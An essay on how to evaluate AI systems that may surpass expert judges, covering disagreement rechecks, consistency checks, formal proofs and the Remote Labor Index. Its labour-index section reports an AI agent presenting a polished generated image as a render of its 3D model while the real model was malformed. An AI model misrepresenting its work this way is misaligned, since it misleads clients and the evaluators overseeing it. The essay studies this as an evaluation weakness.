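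Medical researchers still recheck results when tests disagree. In a British trial of two rapid COVID-19 tests, *Evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of two point-of-care tests for COVID-19*, researchers used antibody tests, additional laboratory tests, and hospital and death records to investigate disagreements between a rapid test and the laboratory test. These are much better evidence than another opinion, but rechecking only the disagreements couldn't reveal an infection that both tests had missed. The researchers made a separate statistical adjustment for errors in the laboratory test.

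*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for microbes in joint fluid, reports the results of retesting samples on which the methods disagreed, but doesn't use those results to recalculate the test's performance. This avoids favouring the new test, though the main figures still count every disagreement against it.

The remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements too. If the system and the experts share 45 errors, they agree on 940 cases, and a random sample of 100 of these will contain about five errors on average. Each error in the sample stands for 9.4 among all the agreements, so five would imply 47 shared errors and lower the system's score from 99.5% to 94.8%. A sample might instead contain three errors or seven, which would give a score of 96.7% or 92.9%.

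A sample without errors offers limited reassurance. If errors are independent, five of the 860 agreements are wrong, and a sample of 100 will miss all five more than half the time. If 24 were wrong, it would still miss them all about 5% of the time. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that researchers have proposed such sampling, but that it needs further study to establish whether it removes enough of the bias.

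If the evaluator rechecks cases by asking more experts with the same training, those experts may confirm the errors that the first experts share with the system, in the sample as well as in the disagreements. Finding those errors requires evidence that doesn't depend on experts already knowing the answer.

### Judging an answer instead of finding it

People can often check an answer that they couldn't have found. Few can work out in their heads which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97. A chess master who would never have considered a program's move may understand it after seeing the moves that follow. So the rating step in the 1997 test can credit a system with an answer that was missing from everybody's own list.

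Experts can better reassess a disagreement with a system when it shows the evidence for its answer. If a program labels a breast biopsy "invasive cancer" and gives no reason, a pathologist who disagrees has nothing new to consider. If it marks the tiny spot where the cells have broken through the duct wall, the pathologist can look there and decide.

Experts can sometimes help even when none of them can judge the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking specialists only about answers in their own field. A heart specialist might not know what is wrong with a patient but still be able to rule out heart failure.

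Suppose 1,000 questions each have four options, only one of which is correct. For each question, the evaluator picks an option at random and asks a specialist in that field to accept or reject it, so the specialist doesn't have to choose between all four. The option is wrong for about 750 of the questions, and the specialists reject it. A system that is right 94% of the time will have chosen the rejected option on about 15 of those 750, or 2%. When the system is wrong on one of these questions, there is a one in three chance that it chose the rejected option, so the evaluator multiplies 2% by three and correctly estimates that the system is wrong 6% of the time.

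The method still assumes that the specialists reject only wrong answers. If they also reject the correct option one time in ten, the system's estimated accuracy falls from 94% to about 85%. The method helps when each expert knows only part of a subject, but it still counts a correct answer as wrong if the relevant specialist rejects it.

Judging also becomes harder when an answer is long. An evaluator can reject a building plan after finding one serious mistake, but can accept it with confidence only after checking everywhere a mistake might be. A system could learn to produce answers whose mistakes are hard to see. Developers increasingly leave the judging to AI, but according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), these AI judges still get their standards from data and criteria that people provided. An AI judge can assess many more answers than a person can,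 but it may repeat people's mistakes across those answers.

### Waiting for the outcome

You don't have to understand a chess program's moves to see that it wins. Results can therefore show that a system is better than every available expert, although a win doesn't show which moves were good.

Patients' later health can provide similar evidence about a diagnosis. To test apps that ask people about their symptoms and advise them whether to see a doctor, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, recommend recruiting people before they fall ill, recording every episode of symptoms, and following up even those who never seek care. A panel would then decide what the diagnosis was and what the person should have done. The panel might not have recognised the illness on the first day, but by then it would know the test results, the treatments and how the illness developed.

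The main obstacle is sample size. Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues divide episodes into four groups, from minor complaints that pass without treatment to acute, life-threatening illness. They assume that an app classifies 90% of each group correctly, and measuring this to within about five percentage points takes 310 episodes per group. They also assume that only 0.5% of episodes are life-threatening, so a study would need 310/0.005 = 62,000 episodes to include enough of them. Two earlier studies recruited 3,812 and 4,456 people from the general population, but each established the diagnosis or the need for care for fewer than 200 of them.

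Even in a study of that size, if an app sends someone to hospital and they recover, the follow-up may not show whether they would have recovered at home. The panel has to judge that, and its members may share a false belief about which treatments work. A randomised trial could compare people who use the app with people who don't, without asking a panel who was right. It would show whether using the app helps on average, but wouldn't identify the correct advice for each person.

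Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful. A forecast about 2040 might influence a decision today, but nobody can score it until 2040.

### Checking for contradictions

Evaluators can test some answers immediately by comparing them with the system's other answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though the answers themselves are unknown. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. In general, if inputs x1, …, xn satisfy a relation P, then their correct answers must satisfy a relation Q. A system f fails the check if

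P(x1, …, xn) is true but Q(f(x1), …, f(xn)) is false.

At least one of its answers is then wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far above human level and evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't affect the game, so the evaluation should stay the same. Across 200,000 random positions, it changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. Even an amateur can tell from such a difference that at least one of the two evaluations is wrong, though a grandmaster may not know which.

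Another check is whether the program's evaluation stays about the same after it plays the move it considers best. In one position from a master-level game, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but this fell to 0 after its recommended move, which allowed White to checkmate. The contradiction revealed a blunder by a program that no human could beat. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures, but only to between about a third and a seventh of what it had been.

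Consistency checks can also be useful when people disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's criminal record worse. We can tell that something is wrong with these decisions without knowing which suspects deserve bail.

Contradictions can set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose a system answers yes or no to 100 questions and to their 100 opposites, and its two answers contradict each other in ten of the pairs. At least ten of the 200 answers are wrong, so the system is right at most 95% of the time. But consistency doesn't set a lower limit, because a system that gets both questions in every pair wrong never contradicts itself.

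Researchers can test whether consistency is nevertheless a sign of accuracy by using questions whose answers they know. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks based on the rules of probability and measured each contradiction by how much money a gambler could make from it. For example, if a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a gambler can bet against both and profit whoever wins. Among the language models they tested, the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9.

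This suggests that consistency can help to rank forecasters before the events happen, at least if the forecasters resemble the models in the study. But when Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove contradictions, it became more consistent only on the checks they had optimised it for, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Developers who train a system to pass a consistency check may therefore make the check less informative.

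Stricter checks may not catch the remaining errors. Zhang and colleagues found that 60% of two AI models' errors on financial questions were highly consistent. When they counted only perfectly consistent answers as reliable, about 58% of the errors still passed. Fluri and colleagues also warn that finding no contradictions doesn't mean there are no mistakes.

### Formal checking

Mathematics has a much stronger check in proof assistants such as Lean, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. If an AI writes a proof that passes, mathematicians can accept it as correct without trusting the AI or even finding the result plausible, including when they could not have found the proof themselves.

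If a system releases only proofs that pass such a check, it is consistent in the 1997 sense, because every answer it gives is acceptable. It may still be far from complete, since the check does not cover problems for which the system finds no proof.

People also have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. Someone who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they wanted. The proof assistant verifies the proof against the statement, but someone who understands the problem must validate the statement itself. That is usually much easier than finding the proof, though it can be difficult when the statement relies on many new definitions.

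Formal checking doesn't help if nobody can write down what a correct answer is. Engineers could prove that a medical program never recommends more than a certain dose, but they can't write a formal definition of ARDS that decides whether a particular cloudy X-ray shows it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* notes that fully open-ended tasks often have neither a single correct answer nor a rule-based checker, so evaluators fall back on human preferences or on AI judges that imitate them.

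### Comparing AI work with professionals' work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a current open-ended evaluation that uses 240 freelance projects, such as designing a product, animating an advertisement or drawing a floor plan. Each project includes a client's brief, the necessary files and the finished work of a paid professional. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project.

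An AI agent receives the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three evaluators separately compare it with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The AI's work is worse, and a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the second standard and is also better overall.

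The evaluators decide by majority, and the automation rate is the share of projects that receive the second or third verdict. The evaluators therefore use the professional's work as a standard of quality, and the AI doesn't have to produce the same design.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model, about twice the figures for Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). Better tools may account for some of the increase since 2025. Agents in the July report, for example, had up to 24 hours per project and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts.

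Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Nearly all the AI work at the time was bad, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of the work would have agreed 94.2% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

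At 41.3%, the best system falls short of the professional on most projects. It's also unclear what rate would make it equal to professionals in general, because a second freelancer of the same skill wouldn't necessarily match the first every time. If evaluators never declared a tie, two equally good freelancers would each win half the comparisons. To find that rate, researchers could have other freelancers do the same projects and score their work the same way.

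The choice of standard matters too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

#### After systems pass the professionals

If evaluators judged a future system's work "at least as good" as the professionals' on every project, its automation rate would be 100%. That would be good evidence that clients who judge work as the evaluators do would accept the system's work. It wouldn't show how much better than the professionals the system was, because a tie and a great improvement count equally towards the rate.

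The index has a second measure that avoids this ceiling. Evaluators compare the work of two AI agents directly, and the results are converted to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Human professionals are fixed at 1,000, and a system that passes them can keep rising. But these ratings depend on which work the evaluators prefer rather than on who wins a game, so an improvement can raise a system's rating only if the evaluators notice it.

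Evaluators may not notice the most important differences. They took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge work that had typically taken a professional more than 11 hours. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator. The actual model was crude and malformed, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

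The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of human evaluators. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models almost correctly. So a judge that is strict enough for weak systems can be too lenient with stronger ones. Human evaluators could also be too lenient with stronger systems, but there would be no better judge to compare them with.

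Evaluators can also be too strict, and might wrongly reject an unfamiliar design from a system that goes beyond current professional practice. To estimate how much money AI could save, Mazeika and colleagues audit every piece of AI work that evaluators marked as successful. This audit can only lower the score, whereas rechecking disagreements with experts biases it upward. Auditing a random sample of the rejected work would show whether evaluators were also rejecting good work.

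For some projects, later outcomes could reveal what evaluators can't see. The index leaves out work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results, although clients eventually learn whether such work succeeded. Researchers could also test some of the existing projects in use, for example by having a jeweller make one ring from the AI's 3D model and another from the professional's.
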